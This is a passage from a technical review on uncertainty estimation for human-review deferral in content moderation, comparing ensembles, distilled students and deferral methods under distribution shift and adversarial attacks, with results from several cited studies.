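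The extended formula also gives a way to test whether an ensemble's disagreement is worth distilling. An operator could take comments with the same average score, split them into high-disagreement and low-disagreement groups, and have several moderators label both. Suppose the model is wrong on half the comments in each group, but moderators are wrong on 10% of the high-disagreement comments and 45% of the low-disagreement ones. Reviewing 100 comments would then reduce the number of wrong labels by 40 in the first group but only 5 in the second. If moderators' error rates were the same in both groups, disagreement would add nothing to the average score for choosing what to review, and mean distillation would be enough.

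## Studies under distribution shift

Operators tune a review queue on past traffic, but traffic keeps changing, and performance usually falls when it does. For example, toxicity classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments performed worse when researchers tested them on news comments. Ensembles should help most here, because their members are freer to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The benefit to a deferral system depends on how much of this disagreement a single student retains and whether a threshold chosen for old scores still suits the new ones.

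### Do ensembles have a special advantage?

Much of the ensembles' reputation comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), who trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and online advertisements, then tested them on increasingly altered data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. For the advertisements, where the model predicts whether a user will click, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random new ones. The table gives the expected calibration error in percent, first for the median altered test set and then for one at the 75th percentile.

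| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ten-member ensemble | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

A temperature fitted on images like those in training helped with mild distortions but left large errors under severe ones, where the ensemble was clearly best. Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five networks. On newsgroup posts, only the ensemble gave consistently more uncertain predictions on topics absent from training than on topics it was trained on.

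The ad-click task is the closest to a safety classifier because it has two classes and its new category values somewhat resemble new code words. On this task, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. The ensemble's probabilities were still more accurate overall. Its median Brier score, which measures squared error, was 0.366, compared with 0.385 for the single network.

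Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did well simply because it was bigger. Doubling the number of filters in a single network made it neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar images. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one network four times as wide both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set of the same classes. The ensemble and the wide network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the new one.

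The two findings are compatible. Doubling the filters did not produce a network as good as the ensemble, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always straightforward to train a single network that matches an ensemble. But their result suggests that an operator who can train a larger network might use that instead of an ensemble as the teacher for mean distillation.

Another test by Abe and colleagues is more troubling for distribution distillation because it concerns the disagreement between ensemble members. Both parts of the ensemble's total uncertainty, the members' average uncertainty and the variance between them, rose on shifted images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost the same for familiar and shifted images.

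The variance was no higher for the shifted images, although it should have been if disagreement were a special sign of unfamiliarity. The result suggests that a single network's uncertainty would reveal a shift about as well as the ensemble's disagreement. Abe and colleagues advise caution in using disagreement to distinguish the sources of uncertainty.

But the shifted images all belonged to the familiar classes. In the translation experiment described earlier, disagreement helped pick out French sentences, which total uncertainty failed to do, so the result from photographs doesn't hold for every kind of unfamiliar input.

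Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer an explanation based on random-feature models, in which training changes only the last layer. They prove that when each model has more features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many such models equals one infinitely wide model. The variance between members therefore measures how far a typical member is from that wide model. This indicates how predictions would change with more capacity, which may differ from how they would change with more data. The explanation is simplified, because real networks train all their layers.

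*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, enough training shrinks the disagreement between ensemble members to zero, even though the data are as uninformative as before. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar result in practice. Networks trained separately on graph data kept agreeing under shift while their errors grew, like the five classifiers that all gave the overlooked threat a score of 0.02. Combining the networks improved the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 3%.

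Recent evidence also favours ensembles. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño. No single network of the same design matched them, and their advantage grew under shift. The single networks were the same size as the ensemble members, so this result does not answer the argument about larger networks. Even Gillis and Trappenberg, who regard ensembles as the gold standard, note that the link between members' diversity and calibration under shift needs deeper theory.

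### Two teachers and one small student

*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Mahmoud Abbasi, September 2026) examines what distilled student networks retain over most of a year. The classifiers identify the web service behind an encrypted connection from the size, timing and direction of its packets. They trained on 102 services from the Czech national research network, and the test added 19 services absent from training.

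Abbasi trained every model on three four-week periods of 2022 and tested it on later traffic. This gave 18 test windows, from 3.5 to 35.3 weeks after training. He recorded ten hypotheses and the analysis in the project's public code history before computing any test result, which left little room to pick favourable outcomes.

One teacher was an ensemble of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total. The other was a single wide network with 10.3 million parameters and nearly the same accuracy. The student had 101,190 parameters, 112 times fewer than the ensemble.

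Comparing a distilled student with an ordinary one cannot show what came from the teacher. Soft targets from any source discourage extreme predictions, so they might change a student in the same way even with no information specific to the teacher. Abbasi therefore kept the student and the training data the same and changed only the teacher. If a student ranks connections more like its own teacher than like an equally accurate teacher it was not trained on, the teacher's identity must be the reason.

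There is one complication. Even a student trained on labels alone ranked connections more like the ensemble than like the wide network, with correlations of 0.749 and 0.707, because an ensemble's averaged scores are closer to any model's. Abbasi subtracts this built-in preference:

shift = (correlation with own teacher − correlation with other teacher) − (the same difference for the student trained on labels).

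The shift was 0.007 for the ensemble's student and 0.026 for the wide network's student. Both were statistically clear, but the first was small, because undistilled students' preferences between two members of the same ensemble typically differed by 0.006 through chance.

These shifts appeared only when Abbasi softened the targets with a temperature of 4. At a temperature of 1, which gave the most accurate student, they were 0.001 and 0.000. The teacher was about 96% accurate on validation data, so its unsoftened probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 and contained little information beyond the label. A guard model that scores nearly all traffic close to zero would have the same problem if used as a teacher. In a later, exploratory test, a student trained only on the ensemble's top choices also had a shift of zero, which is another reason for operators to store probabilities instead of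 verdicts.

### What the students could detect

The table gives averages over the 18 windows. Macro-F1 measures accuracy with equal weight on every known service, and AUROC measures how well each score separates known services from unknown ones.

| Model | Macro-F1 | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.868 |
| Wide network | 0.855 | 0.840 | 0.851 |
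| Student, labels only | 0.806 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| Student, labels only, temperature-scaled | 0.806 | 0.835 | 0.845 |
| Student, label smoothing | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| Student, mean distillation, tuned (temperature 1) | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.843 |
| Student, mean distillation (temperature 4) | 0.790 | 0.809 | 0.824 |
| Student, distribution distillation | 0.801 | 0.742 | 0.835 |

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Unlike a class probability, it changes when the same number is added to every logit. Logits of 4 and 0 give an energy score of 4.02 and a probability of 0.98 for the more likely class, while logits of 1 and −3 give the same probability but an energy score of 1.02.

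By energy score, the distribution-distilled student was the worst detector in the study, 0.092 below the tuned mean-distilled student. By maximum probability, it was only 0.008 below. The energy result is more serious than it may look because a distribution student's concentration usually comes from the same sum of exponentials, so ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by concentration. Concentration should have fallen on unfamiliar services, but it was worse at detecting them than an ordinary student's logits. Abbasi did not test mutual information, which also depends on the average prediction.

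Ordinary distillation did not improve detection either. The tuned student did no better than the same small network trained on labels and then temperature-scaled, which requires fitting one number on validation data. At a temperature of 4, the student did worse.

The student inherited some of the teachers' weaknesses. For unknown services from a familiar category, the student trained on labels had an AUROC of 0.846 using the energy score, compared with 0.805 for the ensemble and 0.788 for the wide network. The ensemble's student at a temperature of 4 reached only 0.788, and the distribution student 0.695. These services resemble a new code word for a known kind of threat more closely than services from an entirely new category do.

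Students also inherited overconfidence from their teachers. Abbasi trained some teachers with an artificial feature that revealed part of the answer, then distilled them into students trained without that feature. These students' calibration error was 0.9 percentage points higher than that of students whose teachers were trained without it. A safety classifier's teacher might similarly learn to rely on a phrase that happens to appear in most of its harmful training examples.

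### Ageing over 35 weeks

Abbasi expected the small student's detection of unknown services to degrade faster than the ensemble's, but the gap narrowed by 0.0004 AUROC per week. In the longest series, the ensemble's AUROC using the energy score fell from 0.869 to 0.784, while the tuned mean-distilled student's fell from 0.854 to 0.793. The student overtook the ensemble after about three months. The same happened in one of the other two series, but the ensemble stayed slightly ahead in the third. The ensemble stayed ahead throughout when maximum probability was the score.

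The student's small size therefore didn't make its performance decline faster over time, but the decline was still large, with macro-F1 falling from 0.902 to 0.687 in the longest series. The three series overlap in time, with 15 of the 18 windows sharing at least a week with another series, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate years would be.

### Information that the output scores missed

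The teachers seemed to have almost no detection ability to pass on, at least when measured by energy. After seeing the main results, Abbasi tested whether the networks had some ability that the scores didn't show. He measured how far a connection's features, taken just before each network's final layer, were from the average for the nearest known service.

With this distance as the score, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.073 higher than that of the student trained on labels, whereas the two were equal with energy. The AUROC of the student distilled at a temperature of 4 was 0.076 higher than the label-trained student's, while the tuned student had no advantage. The distribution student was the worst detector by energy but among the best by distance, 0.077 ahead of the tuned student. Its training had apparently distorted the size of its logits but left its features useful.

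This only partly restores the case for distillation, because label smoothing, which slightly softens each hard label and needs no teacher, produced a student 0.011 better than the distilled one by the same measure. Comparisons between teacher and student are also rough, because the teachers have several times as many features. A feature distance seems worth testing for operators alongside the student's concentration, since it needs no retraining and little extra computation.

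Abbasi says the ensemble's members disagreed little, which left little for the student to learn, and he does not present the study as a refutation of distribution distillation. His evidence is that the members' average AUROC was within 0.015 of the ensemble's. This is inconclusive, because members can be equally good detectors and still disagree about individual connections. With 102 classes, he also had to use proxy targets and cap the concentration. A two-class student could avoid both. The student was far smaller than a single ensemble member, whereas the students in the 2019 image experiments were the same size as one. The data come from one network in one year, and the unknown services were ones he held out himself.

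Even with these limits, the study is unusually relevant to moderation because it used real changes over time instead of artificial blur, and compared distillation with the alternatives that need little compute and that an operator would consider.

### Deferral methods on unfamiliar images

None of those tests involved deferring a case to a person. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two methods trained to defer with five that defer when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. The task was to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, in 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed it. Wundram and Baumgartner expected the uncertainty scores to stay more reliable on unfamiliar images because those methods don't learn when to defer from a particular dataset.

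One of the learned methods adds "defer" as an extra output to the classifier. The other trains a small second network on an ensemble's predictions and uncertainties. The uncertainty methods include SWAG, which trains one network, fits a normal distribution to its weights during training and draws ten networks from that distribution. The table shows performance before any deferral. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, so 0.5 is chance.

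| Method | AUROC, familiar | Balanced accuracy, familiar | AUROC, new camera | Balanced accuracy, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-member ensemble | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.532 | 0.508 |
| Single network's probability | 0.810 | 0.735 | 0.411 | 0.444 |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 0.766 | 0.583 | 0.461 |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 0.674 | 0.606 | 0.541 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.575 | 0.552 |
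| Learned deferral, extra output | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.567 | 0.548 |
| Learned deferral, second network | 0.818 | 0.711 | 0.569 | 0.496 |

On familiar images, both learned methods deferred the right cases at first, but accuracy on the remaining images began to fall at about 15% deferral for one method and 40% for the other. The method with a second network mostly deferred diseased eyes, whether or not the classifier had labelled them correctly. Accuracy rose as more images were deferred using SWAG, the Bayesian network or a single network's own probability, but fell with dropout sampling.

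Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the test images. Blur had little effect, but on noisy images the method with a second network consistently deferred images that the classifier had judged correctly, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended. The results therefore support using some uncertainty scores instead of learned deferral, but they don't support using disagreement in a standard ensemble. They also provide little evidence about small review budgets, because the learned methods ran into trouble only when deferring far more than the 1% of cases that a large platform might review.

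Every method failed on images from a camera absent from the training data. The ensemble recognised 49% of diseased eyes in familiar images but only 4% in these. Wundram and Baumgartner did not evaluate deferral on the new camera's images because no classifier was good enough for it to be meaningful. After a shift this large, an operator needs a new classifier more than a better way to order cases for human review.

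### When an old threshold no longer fits

In the same experiments, small changes to a threshold sometimes made a method defer every image. The scores were so close together that a slight shift in them could have the same effect.

Suppose a platform's uncertainty scores follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of ten million daily messages, or 100,000, go to review. If a change in traffic raises all the scores by one standard deviation, about 9% of messages exceed the threshold, and reviewers receive more than 900,000. If the scores fall by the same amount, reviewers receive only about 4,400. In that case, the classifier may have become confident about messages it misjudges, and the operator might mistake the shorter queue for an improvement.

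Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, give an example of an overfull review queue. Their classifier uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. A missed warm day has a cost of 100, a false alarm 3 and an expert review 1. The system treats a day as unfamiliar if its measurements are farther from the training data than those of 95% of training days, and assumes at least a 50% chance that the classifier is wrong about that day.

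When applied to ten other river stations, the system flagged every day as unfamiliar and sent them all to review. That policy had the lowest loss at eight stations, but only if reviewers had unlimited time and made no mistakes. A team with limited time would have had little guidance on which days to review first, because the system assumed a 50% risk for all of them. Under that assumption, a perfect reviewer reduces expected loss by the same amount, 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49, on nearly every day predicted to be cool, and by 0.5 on nearly every day predicted to be warm.

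The same study shows that adding uncertainty signals can make decisions worse even without a shift. An error estimate that combined six groups of signals, including ensemble disagreement, ranked mistakes better than the classifier's confidence alone (AUROC 0.889 versus 0.869), but the resulting decisions had a higher cost (0.567 a day versus 0.416). Because misses were penalised so heavily, the system had to recognise risks of about 1%, and Yu and colleagues had only 1,195 examples to train it to do so.

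A single threshold can also work for one shift and fail for another. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) rejects patients whose cell measurements look too different from the training data. For patients measured with a different panel, the threshold kept about 60% of the correctly classified cases and only 20% of the misclassified ones. For patients measured at a different time, it kept more than 95% of both, so hardly any mistakes would have reached a reviewer.

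### Monitoring and recalibration

An operator can require more of a threshold than good average performance in the past. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) choose thresholds that determine which answers to automate when a language model picks one answer from a list. They test candidate thresholds on held-out labelled data, from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passes if the upper confidence limit for the error rate among automated answers is below a target of 10%. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

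On data like the calibration data, the error rate has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the target. This guarantee does not cover new kinds of shift, so Saeed and colleagues tested 27 combinations of shifted test data and training run. The error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of them with a learned uncertainty score, 5 to 15 with maximum probability and 9 to 14 with conformal prediction sets. Part of the improvement probably comes from the calibration data, which included two deliberately unfamiliar datasets. A moderation team could likewise calibrate on several past periods or languages instead of only last month's traffic.

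They left a measure of distance from familiar data out of the uncertainty score because distant inputs were often misclassified under some shifts but easy to classify under others. They used the distance only to choose which threshold to apply, and this made little difference.

Some shifts change how common harmful messages are without changing what harmful or harmless messages look like. Suppose a coordinated campaign raises the share of harmful messages from 1% to 3% in this way. The correct odds of harm are about 3.06 times as high for every message, so a message that scored 0.02 now has a true probability of harm of 0.059. Under the earlier cost rule, it should go to a reviewer. But the ensemble's members still score it 0.02, and their disagreement about it does not increase.

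Saeed and colleagues detected changes in how common each class is by counting the labels that the model predicts. A chi-squared test compared the counts in each window of 50 inputs with their usual proportions and caught 95% to 99% of the shifts, which monitors based on confidence or distance had missed. They tested it on news topics, making some 10 or 100 times as common as others. Moderation would need longer windows, because a classifier that normally flags 1% of messages would flag an average of only 0.5 messages in a window of 50. In a window of 5,000, a doubling of the flag rate would raise the expected count from 50 to 100, an increase far larger than the usual standard deviation of about 7. A platform with ten million messages a day receives 5,000 in under a minute.

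The operator can also use the flagged share to estimate the new share of harmful messages, then correct all the scores to match. If a classifier flags 80% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, it flags 1.8% of traffic when 1% is harmful and 3.4% when 3% is. But if the campaign also uses new wording, the 80% figure no longer holds and the correction will be wrong.

Retraining requires labels from the new period. Saeed and colleagues retrain on each new labelled batch but keep the update only if it improves accuracy on held-out examples without losing more than five percentage points on older data. They then certify a separate threshold for the new kind of data. The procedure reached 70.5% accuracy and beat every alternative with the smaller of two models, but trailed them by 0.4 to 1.4 points with the larger one. With a distilled student, the operator would have to update the teacher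 ensemble before distilling it again, because the ensemble's disagreement also reflects the old traffic.

Adjusting the deferral threshold to recent traffic keeps the review queue at the right length without labels, but checking the error rate requires labels, and harmful examples are scarce. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) recommends updating conformal thresholds continuously under drift. It also warns that when fewer than one case in 1,000 is positive, a calibration set may contain fewer than 30 positives, which makes the threshold unstable.

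Random checks of automated decisions also need large samples to detect a rise in rare errors. If the number of harmful messages that slip through rises from one to two per 1,000 automated decisions, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two instead of one, which could easily be chance. A sample of 20,000 would contain about 40 instead of 20, enough to notice, but checking all 20,000 at thirty seconds each would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

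## Robustness tests with adversarial inputs

Distribution shift usually happens without anyone intending to affect a classifier. But some people who post harmful content change it to get past moderation, so an operator also needs to know how an uncertainty score behaves when someone tries to manipulate it. Researchers study this with adversarial inputs, which are inputs changed slightly to alter a model's output. Most of the published tests described here use photographs. The researchers had full access to the networks they attacked, so the results describe a worst case.

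### False confidence and false doubt

An attack that makes the uncertainty score too low creates false confidence and keeps the case out of human review. This does most harm when the classifier's verdict is also wrong, because nobody will correct it. An attack that makes the score too high creates false doubt and fills the queue with cases that don't need review.

Inflated uncertainty scores can also let harmful messages through. Suppose a system normally defers 100,000 of ten million daily messages, which is all its reviewers can handle, and another 100,000 harmless messages wrongly score high enough to go to the top of the queue. With a fixed review budget, reviewers see only those harmless messages and none of the cases they would normally get. If the system instead defers every message above a fixed threshold, their workload doubles.

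An operator can notice false uncertainty from the review queue, because reviewers start to find far fewer mistakes among the cases they read. False confidence doesn't show up there, so the operator would have to check a random sample of automated decisions to find it.

### Right and wrong predictions under attack

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four kinds of network that output a Dirichlet distribution. One was a distribution-distilled student with a five-member teacher ensemble. For CIFAR-10, the student was a VGG-16 network, and the results are averages over five training runs.

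The researchers limited the total change to each image. They measured this change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A total change of 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.009, or roughly two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which a viewer would hardly notice.

In the first test, the attack was designed to make the student predict the wrong class, without taking its uncertainty into account. Kopetzki and colleagues then measured whether the student's uncertainty was still lower for correct predictions than for wrong ones. They measured uncertainty by differential entropy, which is high when the Dirichlet distribution is spread out, and scored the result by the area under the precision-recall curve. As the permitted change to the input grew from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, this score fell from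 97.6% to 78.3%, 18.1% and 0.8%.

The fall looks like a complete collapse of the uncertainty estimate, but part of it has another cause. A random ranking scores about the share of predictions that are right, which is the student's accuracy, and the attack lowers accuracy too. (The paper's text describes wrong predictions as the class to find, but the numbers only fit right ones. At a change of 1.0, 98.5% of predictions were wrong, so even a random ranking would have found wrong ones with a score of about 98.5%.)

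The score also has a lowest possible value, which it reaches when the student is more certain of every wrong prediction than of any right one. For accuracy a, this value is

1 + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) / a.

The table combines the published scores with the published accuracies, in percent. The lowest possible values follow from the formula.

| Permitted change | Score | Chance level (accuracy) | Lowest possible score |
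|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6 | 86.1 | 68.1 |
| 0.1 | 91.8 | 73.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.2 | 78.3 | 59.1 | 38.1 |
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

On unaltered images, the student achieved 83% of the possible improvement over chance. At a change of 0.2 it achieved 47%, so its uncertainty remained useful even though accuracy had fallen by 27 points. At 0.5 the ranking was slightly worse than random, and at 1.0 it was about as bad as possible, with the student least certain about the few predictions it still got right. This is probably because an unsuccessful attack still moves an image towards a wrong class and leaves it close to the boundary, while a successful one moves it well past it.

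Comparing raw scores can also lead to the wrong choice of network. At a change of 0.5, the highest of the four scores was 37.6%, for a Prior Network, which learns from labels and from examples of unfamiliar images. The version tested comes from Malinin and Gales's *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, which aims to improve adversarial robustness. The network kept more of its accuracy than the student did (54.0% compared with 20.5%), but at that accuracy, chance is 54.0% and the lowest possible score is about 34%, so its certainty was almost as misleading as it could be. At a change of 0.2, the distilled student scored 19 points above chance, more than any of the other three.

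The student's robustness depended heavily on the data. On handwritten digits, an input change of 1.0 left it with 91.6% accuracy and a score of 97.6%. On measurements of electric motor currents, a change of only 0.1 reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 12.4% and the score to 11.9%. No single figure from these tests would therefore predict a safety classifier's robustness.

### Detecting altered inputs

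An altered input is not a natural member of the training distribution, so the student might give it high uncertainty, which would make the system defer. Kopetzki and colleagues tested this by mixing altered images with their originals and ranking them by uncertainty. With equal numbers of each, a random ranking would score about 50%, and the lowest possible score is about 31%.

On CIFAR-10, the distilled student's detection score fell from 60.5% at a change of 0.2 to 57.3% at 0.5, 38.7% at 1.0 and 31.4% at 4.0. The student became more certain about the altered images than about the originals, although larger changes should have been easier to detect. Ranking by knowledge uncertainty instead gave almost the same results. On handwritten digits, detection improved with larger changes at first, reaching 96.0% at a change of 2.0.

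The student's detection score also depended on the strength of the attack. On CIFAR-10, at a change of 1.0, the score was 68.7% against a weaker attack and 38.7% against a stronger one. An operator who tested only the weaker attack might conclude that uncertainty gives some warning of manipulation, even though a stronger attack of the same size makes altered images look safer than normal ones.

### Telling familiar from unfamiliar inputs

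Other attacks targeted the uncertainty estimate directly. The researchers altered familiar CIFAR-10 images to raise the student's uncertainty, and unfamiliar photographs of house numbers to lower it. The table shows how well uncertainty then separated the two sets of images, measured as AUROC in percent.

| Permitted change | False doubt: familiar images altered | False confidence: unfamiliar images altered |
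|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| 0.1 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| 0.2 | 63.6 | 66.1 |
| 0.5 | 29.3 | 26.2 |
| 1.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

Both attacks worked about equally well. Suppose the scores of both collections follow bell curves of equal width and the operator's threshold flags 1% of unaltered familiar inputs. Before an attack, the system would send about 23% of unfamiliar inputs to review. A false-confidence attack would reduce that share to about 4% with a change of 0.2 and to less than 0.1% with a change of 0.5. A false-doubt attack would raise the share of familiar inputs sent to review from 1% to about 11% with a change of 0.2 and 51% with a change of 0.5. An operator would therefore see serious effects well before the AUROC fell to 50%.

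Using the student's concentration instead of differential entropy did not help. With attacks aimed at concentration, the AUROC was 61.8% for false doubt and 66.2% for false confidence at a change of 0.2. At a change of 1.0, it was about 10% for both.

On tables of measurements, the student was falsely confident even without an attack. One dataset described small areas of images, and the researchers left the class "sky" out of training. The student's AUROC for detecting sky was 4.1%, so it was almost always more certain about sky than about the classes it knew. An evidential network trained only on labels reached 91.2%. The student's transfer set had no unfamiliar examples, so this may be the same problem as in the spiral experiment, where certainty was also too high far from the data.

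### Certified robustness

A network that resists one attack may still be fooled by a better one, so certification gives a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size. Kopetzki and colleagues adapted a method called randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no change below a certain size can overturn it. For two possible answers, that size is the standard deviation of the noise times the standard normal quantile of the majority's share. If 99% of copies agree and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the guaranteed size is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23.

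Each network classified images as "familiar" or "unfamiliar" using an uncertainty threshold. The researchers chose the threshold for each network that separated the two groups most accurately on validation data. The table gives the percentage of images that the distilled student classified correctly with a certificate. One version of the student had ordinary training, and the other also trained on noisy images.

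| Noise | Ordinary training, familiar | Ordinary training, unfamiliar | Noise training, familiar | Noise training, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.7 | 27.9 | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| 0.2 | 88.7 | 8.7 | 58.0 | 88.1 |
| 0.5 | 53.0 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 45.1 |

With ordinary training and noise of 0.2, the student received correct certificates for most familiar images but for fewer than one in ten unfamiliar ones. A moderation classifier with this pattern would raise few false alarms but would often be wrongly confident about unfamiliar content. Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that each network was robust on either familiar or unfamiliar images, and that noise training still involved a trade-off. For this student, though, noise training clearly improved the balance at the two lower noise levels, and at the lowest it raised the percentage of correct certificates for both groups.

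A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified. This happened for 35.1% of images with ordinary training and noise of 0.1. After training on attacked images, the student classified every image as unfamiliar at noise of 0.5, so its certified answers were correct for all unfamiliar images and no familiar ones. No attacker could change that answer, but a moderation system built this way would send every message to review.

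### Robust training

The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples with their correct labels. Kopetzki and colleagues applied it to the distilled student and repeated the attacks. At a change of 0.2, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 63.9%, and the score for telling right predictions from wrong ones rose from 78.3% to 83.1%. Chance level for that score equals the accuracy, and both rose by 4.8 points, so the ranking was no further above chance than before. Detection of altered images improved only from 60.5% to 62.4%.

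The researchers also trained on images that an attack had altered to change the student's uncertainty. In the false-confidence test at a change of 0.5, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 20.8% to 33.2%. Random order would give about 28%, so the student went from worse than chance to slightly better.

In the peer-reviewed version of their study, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) describe the effect of adversarial training as minor, but report that a different defence, median smoothing, significantly increased robustness. Median smoothing evaluates many noisy copies of an input and uses the median uncertainty, so a few extreme values don't affect the result.

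Smoothing increases the computation a distilled student needs. If it requires 100 noisy copies of each message, the student makes 100 passes per message, compared with five for the unsmoothed ensemble it replaced. The operator could smooth only the messages that score near the review threshold, but would then miss any that an attack had pushed well below it.

### A fragile teacher

The teacher ensemble may itself be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) found that, of the uncertainty methods they tested on images, five-member deep ensembles were the least robust to attacks intended to create false confidence.

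This doesn't show that a student would be equally fragile. A student learns the ensemble's predictions on the transfer set, and two networks can agree there while reacting differently to small changes in the input. The student might lose some of the ensemble's sensitivity or add weaknesses of its own. Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the student but not its teacher, so their results don't show which of the two is more fragile.

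But the finding does rule out fixing the problem just by adding altered inputs to the transfer set. The student learns uncertainty from disagreement among the ensemble's members, so if they confidently agree on those inputs, it will learn false confidence, and matching the teacher more closely will make this worse. The members themselves would first have to become robust to such inputs.

### The case for ordinary adversarial training

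Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks that cause wrong predictions, also protects its uncertainty estimates without a special defence.

Their theory covers two classes. Let z be the true probability of harm and α the network's score. With unlimited data, ordinary training is best when α equals z. Now suppose an attacker can shift the score by β in whichever direction makes the prediction worse. The average loss becomes

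−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β),

which is lowest when α = z − β(2z − 1). This is always at least as close to 0.5 as z is. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the best score is 0.82, and its entropy is 0.68 bits instead of 0.47. Adversarial training therefore makes a network underconfident.

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects against false doubt because entropy is highest at the boundary between the classes, and the training makes that boundary harder to reach. They argue that it also protects against false confidence because the network starts from a higher entropy, so the attacker has to lower it further. The second argument is less convincing because the proof concerns the starting entropy, not how far an attack can lower it. They acknowledge that the theory assumes training reaches an ideal equilibrium, and they present it as a guide to research, not a final theory.

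The underconfidence would cause trouble for a safety classifier when scores are near zero. With β at 0.05, the formula becomes α = 0.05 + 0.9z, so even a message that is certainly harmless scores 0.05. Under the earlier cost rule, the system lets a message through only if it scores below 0.025, so it would let nothing through. The operator could correct the scores if β were the same for every message, since their order would not change. But an attacker who can shift scores by 0.05 could still move a message across the 0.025 threshold in either direction. A classifier that must recognise risks of 2% therefore needs much stronger protection than one that only has to pick the more likely class.

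### Results from 23 robust networks

Ledda and colleagues tested the theory on 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. Fifteen were for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and the tests used 8,000 images from each dataset. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

For each image, the researchers measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy their attacks could produce. On CIFAR-10, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one network on which they consider their attack unreliable. If the entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual, the maximum for ten classes is 2.30, so the attacks could shift uncertainty by 15% to 40% of the maximum. On ImageNet, the range was 20% to 33%.

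The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, using Ledda and colleagues' labels. Underconfidence is accuracy minus stated confidence, in percentage points, so a negative value means overconfidence.

| Network | Accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % | Average span | Underconfidence, no attack | After false-confidence attack | After false-doubt attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 85.7 | 52.5 | 0.34 | 39 | 29 | 44 |
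| C11 | 93.3 | 71.1 | 0.37 | 27 | 19 | 34 |
| C1 | 87.0 | 49.3 | 0.82 | 9 | −6 | 22 |
| C14 | 93.7 | 63.9 | 0.92 | 15 | 4 | 33 |

Networks with robust predictions did not always have robust uncertainty estimates. C14 kept more accuracy under attack than C2, but its span was almost three times as wide. C2's span was narrow partly because it assigned high uncertainty to nearly every image. A network that gave every image the same entropy would have a span of zero but be useless for choosing what to review, so an operator should consider both the span and how well the score ranks mistakes.

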